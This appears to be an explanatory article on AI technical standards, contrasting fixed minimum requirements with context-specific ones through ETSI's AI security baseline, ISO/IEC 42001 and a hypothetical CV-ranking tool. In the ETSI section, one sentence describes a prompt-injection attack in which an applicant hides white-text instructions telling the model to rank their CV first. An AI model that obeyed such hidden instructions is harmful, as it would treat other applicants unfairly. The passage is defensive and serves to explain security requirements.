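# Fixed minimum requirements and context-specific requirements in technical standards for AI

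## What technical standards do, and two ways of writing their requirements

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product, process or organisation, so that many people can use the same ones repeatedly. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, the tests smoke alarms must pass and how laboratories keep records. In artificial intelligence, they cover matters such as how a supplier documents its training data, tests a model for errors and manages risk. The formal definition in ISO/IEC's drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021) is narrower and covers only documents that rest on consensus and that a recognised body has approved. To reach consensus under ISO/IEC procedures, a committee has to resolve substantial objections before it goes ahead.

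People who write a standard for AI have to decide how much of it should be the same for everyone. They can set one minimum that every system or organisation has to meet, or they can require controls that fit each use and its risks. Most standards do some of both.

### Who writes standards, and how they gain force

Two organisations run the main worldwide standards system, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission). Their members are national standards bodies, which take part through technical committees. Europe has three standards organisations: CEN for most fields, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the European standards for AI.

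Gornet and Maxwell (2024) explain in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that these standards bodies are private associations. Their experts come from companies, research institutes and public bodies, and their employers usually pay the membership fee. Industry is the largest group of stakeholders at ISO. Almost a third of CEN's publications come from ISO, and 73% of CENELEC's come from IEC, so an international committee's choice often becomes the European one too.

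The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency that publishes much of its work on AI and security as guidance, including baselines (predefined starting sets of controls) and profiles (outcomes selected from a framework for a sector or technology). NIST's documents have no formal standing in Europe, but Gornet and Maxwell expect them to influence what European committees write.

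None of these texts is binding by itself. ISO/IEC say this and add that a law or contract can make a document binding by referring to it. In the EU, the standards with a legal role are harmonised standards, which the European bodies write at the European Commission's request. A supplier that follows one cited in the EU's Official Journal gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. Suppliers can prove compliance in other ways, but Gornet and Maxwell argue that these cost so much and carry so much commercial risk that the voluntary standard becomes close to compulsory.

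Buyers can have a similar effect without legislation. A public hospital can name a standard in its tender, and suppliers that do not conform lose the sale. A bank can write the same standard into its contract with a supplier, so that departing from the standard breaches the contract. Liability has a less direct effect. A court deciding whether a supplier took reasonable care may treat a recognised standard as evidence of what careful suppliers do.

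### Requirements, and how people check them

The verbs in a standard show which provisions are mandatory. "Shall" marks a requirement, which ISO and IEC define as objectively verifiable criteria that an organisation has to meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, meaning that the committee thinks one course particularly suitable but an organisation can take another and still conform. "May" gives permission and "can" describes a possibility. ISO and IEC reserve "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as national law or the laws of nature. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), CEN and CENELEC use these verbs in the same way.

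Verifiable requirements are harder to write for AI than for most products. ISO and IEC forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because two inspectors could disagree about whether a product meets them. A committee writing a standard for bolts can specify a load in newtons instead, but human oversight of an AI system has no such unit. If the right amount of oversight depends on the use, a committee cannot simply pick a number either. It can instead require the organisation to set its own criterion, record the reasons and keep evidence of having met it. An auditor can verify all of that, although the audit may reveal little about whether the criterion was a good one.

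Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard for the field, classifies these checks by who does them. In a first-party check, a supplier checks its own product or hires a consultant to do so on its behalf. If the supplier then issues a statement that the product conforms, that statement is called a declaration. In a second-party check, a customer audits the supplier. The standard includes government purchasing bodies among these customers. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. If a third party issues the statement of conformity, the result is called certification.

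An accreditation body examines the certifiers themselves and attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent. A software company that holds a certificate from an accredited certifier is therefore certified but not accredited.

Buyers can easily overestimate what a certificate shows. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. It also covers only the object the assessor examined. A certificate for a supplier's management system is evidence about how the supplier runs its business, but the supplier's product could still perform badly.

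### A fixed minimum and a context-specific requirement

A minimum requirement, or floor, is the same for everyone in a standard's scope, and no risk assessment can remove it. The content of a context-specific requirement depends on the system's use, sector, users or assessed risk. Both can use "shall". An organisation that is required to choose controls to fit its risks must still do so, even though another organisation may satisfy the same clause with different controls.

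A software company might sell the same tool for ranking job applicants' CVs to a hospital, a bank and a small shop. The tool scores each CV against the job description and lists the best matches first. The hospital uses it to recruit nurses, and a person has to check their professional registration. The bank uses it on thousands of applications for a few dozen graduate posts, so nobody reads most of the CVs that the tool ranks low. The shop hires one or two sales assistants a year and has no personnel department or technical staff.

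The main danger is that the tool ranks some applicants lower for reasons unrelated to the job. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after finding that it disproportionately recommended men. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, trace the bias to historical training data in which male applicants heavily outnumbered women. The EU's 2024 AI law classes CV-sorting software for recruitment as a high-risk use, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The law's rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

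A fixed minimum for this tool might read: "The system shall record every ranking and the model version that produced it, and shall keep the record for twelve months." Another might require the supplier to compare the scores of men and women on a test set before each release. The hospital, the bank and the shop would all get the same log and the same test, and none of them could drop either by arguing that its own risk was low.

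A context-specific requirement might read: "The organisation shall identify the groups of applicants whom the system could disadvantage, and shall apply testing and human review in proportion to that risk." The hospital might check whether the tool marks down nurses who trained abroad or took a career break. The bank, with thousands of applicants, could compare scores across many groups and have recruiters read a random sample of the low-ranked CVs. Statistics would be of little use to the shop. If six men and six women apply and the tool puts three men and one woman in its top four, men are selected at three times the rate of women, but replacing one man with one woman would make the rates equal. The owner would do better to read all twelve CVs.

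The example also shows how the two kinds of requirement combine. The second clause sets a fixed minimum by requiring all three customers to look for groups at risk, and only the testing and review that follow vary. ISO's management system standards for information security and for AI combine them in the same way. Every organisation follows a common process and produces a statement of applicability, in which it justifies the controls it has chosen and those it has left out.

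Whether a requirement counts as a floor also depends on how widely the standard applies. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, suggest that the Commission could treat a consistent 20% disparity in scores between protected groups as a reason to investigate a system that evaluates people for jobs. They say the threshold might be much lower for a system that decides access to medical services. The 20% figure would be a floor in a standard for recruitment software, but in a standard for all AI systems it would be one of several values that depend on the use.

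### Three other distinctions

Discussions of standards often run this pair together with three others.

Horizontal and vertical describe a standard's scope. A horizontal standard applies across sectors and types of system, while a vertical standard covers one sector, product or type of system. Sometimes horizontal standards contain the fixed minimum requirements and vertical ones the context-specific requirements, but this is not always so. A horizontal standard can consist almost entirely of context-specific requirements, and IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, comes close. As Pouget and Zuhdi describe it, the user assigns one of four safety integrity levels according to the risk that a failure would pose, and the level determines which measures to take. A vertical text can also consist almost entirely of fixed minimum requirements. The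 Commission's specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV covers one narrow class of product, and it sets the number of experiments, who should administer the test and the thresholds for acceptance.

For AI, Bisconti and Galisai want to put most of the fixed numbers in vertical, sector-specific documents. Horizontal standards would supply common test methods and forms of evidence. Sector profiles would add the thresholds, because a miss rate accepted in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

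The terms "prescriptive", "performance-based" and "management-based" describe what a rule tells people to do. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report on safety rules for high-hazard industries, distinguishes rules about means from rules about ends, and rules aimed at one contributor to a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. Combining these two distinctions gives four designs. The last column of the table applies them to the CV tool.

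| Design | Example from the National Academies | Possible rule for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Install a particular type of valve | Remove names and photographs before scoring |
| Performance-based | Pass a test for shock resistance | Keep the gap between men's and women's average scores below a stated figure |
| Management-based | Establish and carry out a safety management programme | Analyse the risk of discrimination, plan controls and review the plan |
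| General duty or liability | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards | Do not discriminate unlawfully, or pay damages |

People use these labels inconsistently. Some professionals call management-based rules "performance-based", and the National Academies point out that such rules are prescriptive in the ordinary sense, since they tell firms how to manage themselves. ISO and IEC prefer performance requirements wherever possible. In their example, a design requirement for a table would specify four wooden legs, while a performance requirement would state how stable and strong the table must be when tested. Either would set a fixed minimum for every table the standard covers. A management-based rule can also set a fixed minimum. For example, "Every organisation shall review its risk plan once a year" requires the same thing of a hospital, a bank and a shop.

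The terms "binding" and "voluntary" describe a text's legal force, which can change while the wording stays the same. The twelve-month logging rule is voluntary as part of a published standard, but it binds the bank's supplier once the supplier signs a contract that cites the standard. The rule's content is fixed in both cases. Binding law can also be highly context-specific. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to use data with "appropriate statistical properties", and Pouget and Zuhdi explain that each supplier has to work out what is appropriate from the risks of its own product.

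### Why the choice is disputed

The case against fixed rules starts with how varied AI is and how quickly it changes. The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* credits Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, with the view that prescriptive rules suit risks that are relatively stable and common to all the regulated firms. Coglianese and Crum think AI does not meet these conditions, and they recommend management-based regulation, which would require firms to monitor their own systems. For example, a regulator could ban racial variables from AI models used in hiring, but a model can still learn to discriminate from zip codes that correlate with race, and the ban may prevent developers from finding the problem.

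This is a good objection to a rule about inputs. It is weaker against a minimum requirement that every supplier test the rankings for disparities, and Coglianese and Crum themselves accept uniform performance tests for narrow applications such as AI-assisted brakes. A CV-ranking tool is harder to classify because its task is narrow, but the jobs and applicants differ from one customer to the next, and the supplier may build it on a general-purpose language model whose abilities change with each release.

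Flexible requirements also have drawbacks, mostly for the people who carry them out and check them. An inspector can quickly see whether a firm has installed a particular valve. But according to the National Academies, a regulator may lack the expertise to judge a firm's own management plan, and smaller firms may need to hire or train people to write one. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, an early and influential analysis, likewise found some ambiguity over what counts as good management. The shop owner with twelve CVs may need a fixed rule more than the bank does, because the owner has nobody to work out a better one.

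Neither argument is conclusive, because each rests on claims about how standards work once organisations use them. The open questions are which kind of requirement keeps up better as AI capabilities change and which produces better compliance. Better compliance here means that organisations carry out the requirements fully and the harm goes down, whether or not they hold a certificate.

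## Fixed minimum requirements: what they can and cannot specify

A fixed minimum can require or ban a design feature, set a numerical limit, require a process, or require a disclosure. Some of these are much easier to check than others, and some suit far more uses of AI, so a good argument against a universal accuracy limit may not apply to a universal duty to publish error rates.

The four kinds of requirement overlap with the regulatory designs that the National Academies describe. A ban on a feature is prescriptive, and a requirement to follow a process is management-based. A numerical limit is performance-based if it applies to a result, such as an error rate, and prescriptive if it applies to a means, such as how long to keep a log. The National Academies have no separate category for disclosure.

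| Kind of minimum | Possible rule for the CV tool | How an assessor would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Design feature | No two customers shall receive the same default password | Compare two new accounts |
| Numerical limit | Average scores for men and women shall differ by at most 3 points in 100 on a stated test set | Run the test |
| Process | The supplier shall test each new version before release | Look for test records, then judge whether the test was any good |
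| Disclosure | The supplier shall publish error rates for men and women separately | Read the publication and compare it with the test records |

### A banned feature: the shared default password

If a manufacturer ships every camera with the same password, anyone who learns it can log in to every camera whose owner hasn't changed it. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), a European standard for connected household products such as baby monitors and door locks, opens its security provisions with a ban on this practice. StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645 v2.1.1*, a copy of provisions from the 2020 edition, states that once a device has left its factory default state, its passwords "shall be unique per device or defined by the user".

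The rule lets manufacturers choose how to comply. They can print a different password on each unit, make the owner choose one, or design a product that uses no passwords. A tester can check compliance by buying two units and comparing them. The rule also suits every product in scope, because no baby monitor or door lock needs the same password as thousands of others, and manufacturers can avoid shared passwords at little cost.

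The password ban is unusually exact even within its own standard. The next provision requires manufacturers that pre-install unique passwords to generate them with a mechanism that "reduces the risk of automated attacks", and two testers could disagree about how much reduction is enough. ETSI describes the provisions as mostly outcome-focused rather than prescriptive, and expects other standards to add fully testable requirements for particular devices.

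### ETSI's baseline for AI security

ETSI has also written a baseline for the security of AI systems. It first published the baseline in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and 72 separate items (ETSI, 2025). After an approval procedure from September to December, ETSI adopted it as a full European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standards (ETSI, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025).

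The standard is voluntary. Its entry in the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body (*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, 2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation, which suggests that following the standard brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

The standard covers AI systems intended for deployment, including generative ones, but not systems that academics build only for research. Under its definitions, the supplier of the CV tool is a "developer", the hospital, the bank and the shop are "system operators", and their recruiters are "end-users".

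Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain "shall" and the other 23 only "should". Roughly thirty of the 49 require a process, about ten concern the system's design or development environment, and nine require a disclosure. None sets a numerical limit. Some provisions do two things at once, so sorting them takes judgement. For example, developers have to supply security patches where possible and notify operators about them.

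The process requirements include keeping an inventory of assets, analysing threats, training staff in AI security, and maintaining plans for incidents and recovery. Developers and operators also have to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. So if the CV tool runs on another company's language model, the tool's supplier can't rely only on that company's published test results.

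One design requirement is that developers separate the environments where they build and tune models from the rest of their systems. Developers and operators may give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, so a CV tool that reads applications from the bank's personnel database should not be able to change the payroll. Both must also ensure that the system can withstand adversarial attacks, such as an applicant hiding an instruction in white text that tells the model to rank that CV first. But the standard does not specify a test for this or an acceptable success rate for attackers. ETSI refers readers to a separate document, TS 104 216, for guidance on assessing systems against the provisions.

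The disclosures go mostly to operators and end-users. Developers have to release cryptographic hashes, short codes that customers can use to confirm that nobody has altered a model file. Operators have to explain a system's limitations to end-users and warn them before a model update. Developers and operators both have to publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. None of the nine disclosures requires anyone to tell applicants how the tool ranked them. The standard deals only with security, so a tool could meet all 49 mandatory provisions and still mark women down.

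The standard omits numbers in some places where they would seem natural. Developers who let outside customers query a model must limit attacks through that channel, and the standard suggests restricting how often customers can query it, but gives no figure. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but the standard sets no period for keeping the logs. A single figure would probably not suit both a bank with thousands of applications and a shop with twelve.

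Some of this baseline is context-specific. Operators have to apply controls to the risks they find, but may consider cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", so only the duty to look for threats and respond to them is the same for everyone. Other provisions require "appropriate" measures or "proportionate" protections, which also vary with context.

The fixed requirements can still be a burden for a small operator. The shop owner would have to analyse threats, investigate the supplier, test the tool before using it, and keep an incident plan and a tested recovery plan. The supplier has to help with the testing, but the shop still has as many requirements to meet as the bank.

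When it announced the standard, ETSI (2026) said that a forthcoming technical report, TR 104 159, would apply the principles to generative AI and add more prescriptive specifications where necessary. This division between a general standard and a narrower, more detailed document resembles the arrangement for household devices and the split that Bisconti and Galisai propose.

### Why one accuracy limit cannot serve every use

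Accuracy is the hard case for fixed minimums, because a number looks objective and every buyer would like one. Suppose a standard required all AI systems that classify people or things to be at least 90% accurate, and each customer of the CV tool interviewed every applicant above a cut-off score.

The tool's sensitivity is the share of qualified applicants it selects, and its specificity is the share of unqualified applicants it rejects. In this example, both are 90% and 1,000 people apply.

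| | Half are qualified | 5% are qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 50 |
| Qualified and selected (90%) | 450 | 45 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 950 |
| Unqualified but selected (10%) | 50 | 95 |
| Total selected | 500 | 140 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 450/500 = 90% | 45/140 = about 32% |

For any share *p* of qualified applicants, the last row is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). The tool is the same in both columns, but in the second, two out of three interviews go to people who can't do the job, because there are so many more unqualified applicants for the tool to misclassify.

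Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is 90% in both pools, so it does not show the difference. A useless tool that rejected everybody would be 95% accurate in the second pool, so a standard that required 92% accuracy would admit that tool and exclude the working one.

The committee could instead require that 90% of the people selected be qualified. With sensitivity unchanged, the tool could then let through only about five of the 950 unqualified applicants in the second pool, compared with 95 now. Whether a tool meets this requirement depends partly on who applies, which the supplier does not control. The existing tool might pass easily at a hospital that attracts mostly trained nurses but fail at a bank that receives many applications from unqualified graduates.

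The example rests on two simplifying assumptions. The first is that sensitivity and specificity are the same across the pools, although unqualified applicants may be easier to spot for some jobs than for others. The second is that somebody knows who is qualified. In recruitment, the only available record may be past recruiters' decisions, and a tool could then score well by copying their prejudices, as Amazon's experimental system did.

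The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that any accuracy figure depends on four choices, each partly technical and partly a value judgement. They work through these choices for software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer.

The first choice is what to measure. One app for detecting melanoma was advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that always answered "no cancer" could score about as well. Accuracy also gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. A developer can penalise missed cancers more heavily, but has to decide how much more, which means weighing deaths against unnecessary examinations.

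A standards committee also has to decide how to combine several measures. A single score is easy to compare with a limit, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight the developer gave each type of error. Separate scores are more transparent, although the committee would need to set a limit for each.

A third choice is how to measure performance. Developers often try to give their test data the right proportions of men and women, ethnic groups and ages. With limited data, they may get each proportion right separately and still have too few Black women, for example, to see that the system works badly for them. Small test sets also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the CV tool finds 45 of 50 qualified applicants in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 79% to 96%. A rule that requires only "90%" does not specify whether this result passes.

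The last choice is the acceptable level. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while software that supports a family doctor might need only a lower level. Even "as good as a human" is ambiguous, because the human could be an average doctor or the best one.

They conclude that across the AI Act's high-risk uses "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work". Their evidence is one worked case rather than a trial of actual thresholds, but the arithmetic for the CV tool also supports the conclusion. It is less secure for narrow standards. The EU already sets acceptance thresholds for HIV tests, where everyone agrees on what the test is for and which errors matter. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that task-specific AI standards will include such thresholds, because European standards bodies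 tend to avoid hard value judgements and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. These obstacles are different from the difficulty of setting uniform thresholds for all high-risk uses, and committees could overcome them one field at a time.

A fixed disclosure requirement avoids much of the difficulty. A standard could require every supplier of recruitment software to report sensitivity and specificity separately for men and women, along with the size and make-up of the test set. The bank could then use its own share of qualified applicants in the formula to calculate that it should expect about 32%, though the shop owner might need the supplier to do the calculation. The supplier would have the same duty to every customer, and each customer would decide whether the result was good enough.

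### When a fixed rule is worth the cost of writing it

Even where a committee could write an exact rule, doing so may take more work than it saves. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic comparison of the two in law. It defines a "rule" as a command whose content lawmakers settle in advance, such as a speed limit, and a "standard" as one whose content is settled only after people have acted, such as "drive with reasonable care". Technical standards can contain both, so this section calls them "fixed text" and "open text" to avoid confusion.

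Fixed requirements typically take more effort to write than open ones, because somebody has to find the right answer beforehand. Open requirements tend to take more effort to apply, because each person has to work out what the text means for their own case, and so does whoever judges them later. A fixed requirement therefore saves more effort the more often people apply it.

A simple inequality expresses this. Let *F* and *O* be the costs of writing the fixed and the open text, *f* and *o* the costs of applying each of them once, and *n* the number of applications. The fixed text is cheaper overall when

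*F* + *nf* < *O* + *no*, or *n* > (*F* − *O*) / (*o* − *f*).

In an invented example, a standard on recruitment software costs €2,000,000 to write with fixed requirements, because the committee has to commission tests and agree on limits, and €200,000 with context-specific ones. Each time the standard is applied to a system, the supplier works out what it requires and an assessor checks the result, which costs €5,000 with fixed requirements and €25,000 with context-specific ones. Fixed requirements therefore cost €1,800,000 more to write but save €20,000 per application, so the two versions cost the same at 90 applications (€2,450,000 each), and the fixed version is cheaper beyond that.

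AI complicates this because a standard may not last long. If the committee has to rewrite it every year, it spends the extra €1,800,000 each time, and recovering that money takes 90 applications a year. If the standard lasts three years, 30 a year are enough. Both figures assume that the fixed and open versions need rewriting equally often. If the fixed version lasts one year and the open version three, the fixed version needs about 97 applications a year.

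The calculation also assumes that both texts prevent the same amount of harm, that every application costs the same, and that it doesn't matter who pays. Different assumptions can change the result greatly.

| Change to the example | Applications needed for the fixed text to be cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| The fixed text fits some systems badly, at an average loss of €10,000 per application | 180 |
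| Assessors share their interpretations, so applying the open text costs only €10,000 | 360 |
| The average loss from bad fit reaches €20,000 | The fixed text is never cheaper |

A horizontal standard covers thousands of systems, so it will easily pass 90 applications, but a fixed rule is also most likely to fit badly there. A vertical standard fits better but may have too few users to justify the expense. The ban on shared passwords covers a huge number of devices and fits all of them. A universal accuracy limit would have just as many applications, but the losses from bad fit would probably outweigh the savings.

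Kaplow separates how detailed a requirement is from when its content is settled, so a fixed requirement can still be detailed. For example, a committee could set different limits in advance for nursing, graduate recruitment and retail. These limits would fit each field better but take more drafting.

The article also predicts that people who can find out cheaply what a rule requires are more likely to follow it than to follow an open text whose meaning is settled only after they act. The shop owner, who hires two assistants a year, will not spend €25,000 on interpreting a clause about proportionate testing, and will guess what it means or ignore it. The open text then seems inexpensive only because the owner never really applied it. But the prediction comes from an economic model of law, and it still needs evidence from organisations that follow technical standards.

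### Does a minimum become a maximum?

Critics of fixed minimums worry, with some reason, that organisations will do only what the text requires. A certificate does not show a buyer whether a supplier barely passed or went much further. A supplier that expects a court to accept conformity as evidence of reasonable care also gains little protection from extra work.

How much harm this does depends on what organisations would have done otherwise. Suppose three suppliers of CV-screening tools compare scores across two, five and nine groups of applicants, and a new standard requires five. The first supplier has to add three groups, so if the third keeps testing nine, the total number of groups tested rises from 16 to 19. If the third cuts back to five, the total falls to 15, although the applicants the first supplier had left out are still better off. A minimum can therefore improve the worst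 practice while lowering the average, and only measurement can show which effect is larger.

Standards bodies can also raise minimum requirements over time. ETSI presents its provisions for household devices as protection against elementary attacks and expects future revisions to turn current recommendations into requirements as products improve. Until then, manufacturers may skip a recommendation, but they must record a justification for each one they do not fulfil or consider inapplicable, according to the provisions that StrictDoc reproduces.

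This answers the objection only if the revisions happen and the justifications are more than boilerplate. ETSI's AI standard is weaker on both points because it has no general duty to justify unmet recommendations and no stated plan to make them mandatory. The number of provisions also stayed at 72 when the document went from technical specification to European standard.

The objection applies unevenly to the four kinds of minimum. Nobody can exceed a ban on shared passwords, so stopping at the minimum does no harm there. The objection is stronger for numerical limits, because a supplier allowed a gap of 3 points between men's and women's scores has little reason to reduce it to 1. Suppliers can reduce a required process to paperwork. Disclosure can give suppliers a reason to improve if buyers compare the published figures, since a supplier with a gap of 1 point can advertise it. A bank with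 a procurement department may well make that comparison, but the shop owner probably won't.

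## ISO management system standards: a common process with selectable controls

ETSI's baseline for AI security gives every developer and operator the same list of provisions. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation (ISO, 2023). Organisations that claim conformity with it all follow the same process for finding and reducing risks, but each chooses its own safeguards and checks them against a list of 38 controls.

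A management system, in ISO's sense, is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run some part of its work. For the company that makes the CV tool, it would include the procedure for testing a new version, the person who approves the release, and the meeting where directors review the year's complaints. The standard is also open to organisations that only use AI, so the hospital, the bank and the shop could seek certificates too.

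### How the design developed

ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, first appeared in 1987 and drew on an earlier British standard. It required firms to control how they worked, but let them and their customers decide how good the product should be. A new edition came out in 2026, and ISO says it keeps the familiar structure.

ISO has since made this separation a rule. Its drafting rules for management system standards forbid committees to include product specifications, test methods or "performance levels (i.e. setting of limits)" for what the organisation sells (ISO, 2021). The committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 therefore could not have set a maximum gap between men's and women's scores, even if its members had agreed on one.

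The same rules give all these standards identical clause numbers and titles and much identical text. Clauses 4 to 10 cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. A maker that already holds an ISO 9001 certificate can extend its existing audits and reviews to AI. A single amendment to the shared text also applies to every field. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft on which its members voted that year, added a sentence on climate change to the common template. As a result, the CV tool's maker must determine whether climate change is relevant to its AI management system.

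The common template has no list of controls and no statement of applicability. Both were in BS 7799, a British information security standard, in the 1990s, and passed into ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls, according to ISMS Owner's *Statement of Applicability*. ISO/IEC 42001 follows ISO/IEC 27001 closely on both. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls ISO/IEC 42001 a sibling of ISO/IEC 27001 and not its descendant, because both follow the common template. This is right only about clauses 4 to 10.

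### The process, step by step

The maker of the CV tool starts by working out its role, the issues that affect its aims, and the needs of interested parties, which would include customers, regulators and job applicants. It then decides and records which of its activities the management system covers. Its top management adopts an AI policy that includes commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. It also assigns responsibility for conformity and reporting on performance to named roles.

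The maker next sets its own risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks and estimates how serious each would be for the company, individuals and society and, where that makes sense, how likely each is. It ranks the results against its criteria. The method must be consistent enough that two assessments can be compared. An optional annex suggests where to look for risks, under headings such as level of automation and technology readiness, according to the contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023).

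The impact assessment is the main addition for AI. A risk assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives, whereas an impact assessment starts from the people the system affects. It has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The maker may have designed its tool to rank CVs, but it can foresee that a busy bank will reject the bottom half of the list, so it has to assess how that would affect applicants.

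The maker then decides how to treat the risks and which controls this requires. It compares its list with Annex A only afterwards, to check that it has not overlooked any necessary controls. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in the annex under nine objectives. They cover policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The maker can also design further controls or take them from other sources. It records the result in a statement of applicability and draws up a treatment plan. The designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

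Once the system is running, the maker repeats its risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. An impartial internal auditor checks whether staff follow both the standard and the company's own rules. Top management reviews the findings and decides what to change.

The standard also distinguishes fixing a fault from removing its cause. Suppose the internal auditor finds that the maker released 3 of the last 20 versions of the tool without testing them. Testing those three is the correction. The maker also has to find out why this happened and prevent it from happening again, for instance by changing its release software to block any version without a test report.

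### Where the minimum lies

In ISO/IEC 42001, the fixed minimum is the process, and most of what the process produces is context-specific.

| What every organisation must do | What each organisation decides |
|---|---|
| Document the scope of its management system | Which activities fall inside |
| Set criteria for acceptable risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| Assess risks and impacts | The method, and how serious each risk is |
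| Compare its controls with Annex A | Which controls are necessary |
| Justify each inclusion and exclusion | The reasons |
| Carry out internal audits and management reviews | How often |

ISO/IEC 27001 states that an organization cannot claim conformity if it leaves out any of clauses 4 to 10. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such sentence, but its clauses use "shall", which has the same effect under ISO/IEC drafting rules.

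Annex A is harder to interpret because ISO labels it "normative", a word that normally signals requirements. Organisations must compare their controls with the annex, but ISO notes that they may not need all the controls in it. They can exclude a control if, for example, the risk assessment does not find it necessary and no outside rule requires it. They can also exclude a control for one AI system and keep it for another.

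Excluding the annex's controls for an AI policy and for allocating roles would make no practical difference, because clause 5 requires both anyway. A law or a customer's contract can also require a control that the organization would otherwise exclude. If the hospital's contract requires event logs, the maker can't justify excluding them on the ground that nobody requires them.

### An extract for the CV tool

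The maker's statement of applicability would run to at least 38 rows. The two below are invented, and they paraphrase the controls.

| Control | Included? | Justification | Status and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation: define how and when to test the system | Yes | Risk 7 (high): the tool may rank women or applicants with career breaks lower for reasons unrelated to the job | In use; one test report per release |
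| A.8.3 External reporting: give outsiders a way to report harm caused by the system | No | The maker has no contact with applicants. Contracts oblige customers to take complaints and forward them within ten days. No law requires the maker to run its own channel | Not applicable |

The second justification is reasonable in principle, but it depends on customers forwarding complaints, and the shop owner has no personnel department to do this. An applicant the shop rejects may not know that software ranked their CV. An auditor can check that the contracts contain the clause and count the complaints that have arrived. If there have been none in two years, either the tool is harmless or the arrangement is not working, and the auditor can't tell which from the document alone.

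ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the last column. ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to state whether they have implemented each control they include, but the equivalent clause in the AI standard omits this. *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template*, from the software vendor Aona, adds a status column anyway and advises that "in progress" is an acceptable entry. Without that column, a buyer who sees only "included: yes" may assume that a control is in operation when it is still only planned.

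According to DEWR, Australia's employment department, a statement of applicability in information security shows that an organisation has considered a comprehensive set of candidate controls and has reasons for its choices. Those reasons can be very general. Thomas, a company that sells psychometric tests to employers, has made its *Statement of Applicability* (2025) public. It marks the control on threat intelligence as applicable on the grounds that such intelligence provides insights for addressing potential threats. That would be true of any company, and it doesn't identify a risk that Thomas faces. This is only one entry, and the general reason is harmless because Thomas adopted the control. An equally general reason for excluding a control would matter more.

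### Two certified makers with different safeguards

Suppose two companies follow every clause of the standard and make competing tools that score CVs out of 100. On the same test data, each tool scores men an average of 5 points higher than women.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable gap | 3 points | 8 points |
| Groups compared | Sex, age, ethnicity, career breaks | Sex |
| Reporting channel for applicants | Yes | Excluded, with a justification |
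| Response to the 5-point gap | Delay the release and retrain the model | Accept the risk and record the approval |

Both makers can be certified. Maker B has set criteria, tested against them and obtained its managers' approval, as the process requires. An 8-point limit may still violate discrimination law, which Maker B's own policy commits it to obey, but a court would decide that, not an auditor.

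The stricter company also runs the greater risk of failing its audit. Under ISO's guidance to committees, a nonconformity includes breaking a requirement that the organisation adopted for itself. If Maker A released its tool with the 5-point gap, an auditor could report a nonconformity, while Maker B could release an equally biased tool without breaking any rule of its own. Treating a company's own number as a requirement gives the auditor something exact to check, but it also gives companies a reason to adopt easy numbers.

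### Who certifies, and under which rules

ISO writes the standards but leaves certification to other bodies. All accredited certifiers of management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021-1. Those that certify AI management systems also follow ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. NABCB, an Indian accreditation body, lists the requirements of both standards side by side in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certifier has to show where its own procedures meet each requirement.

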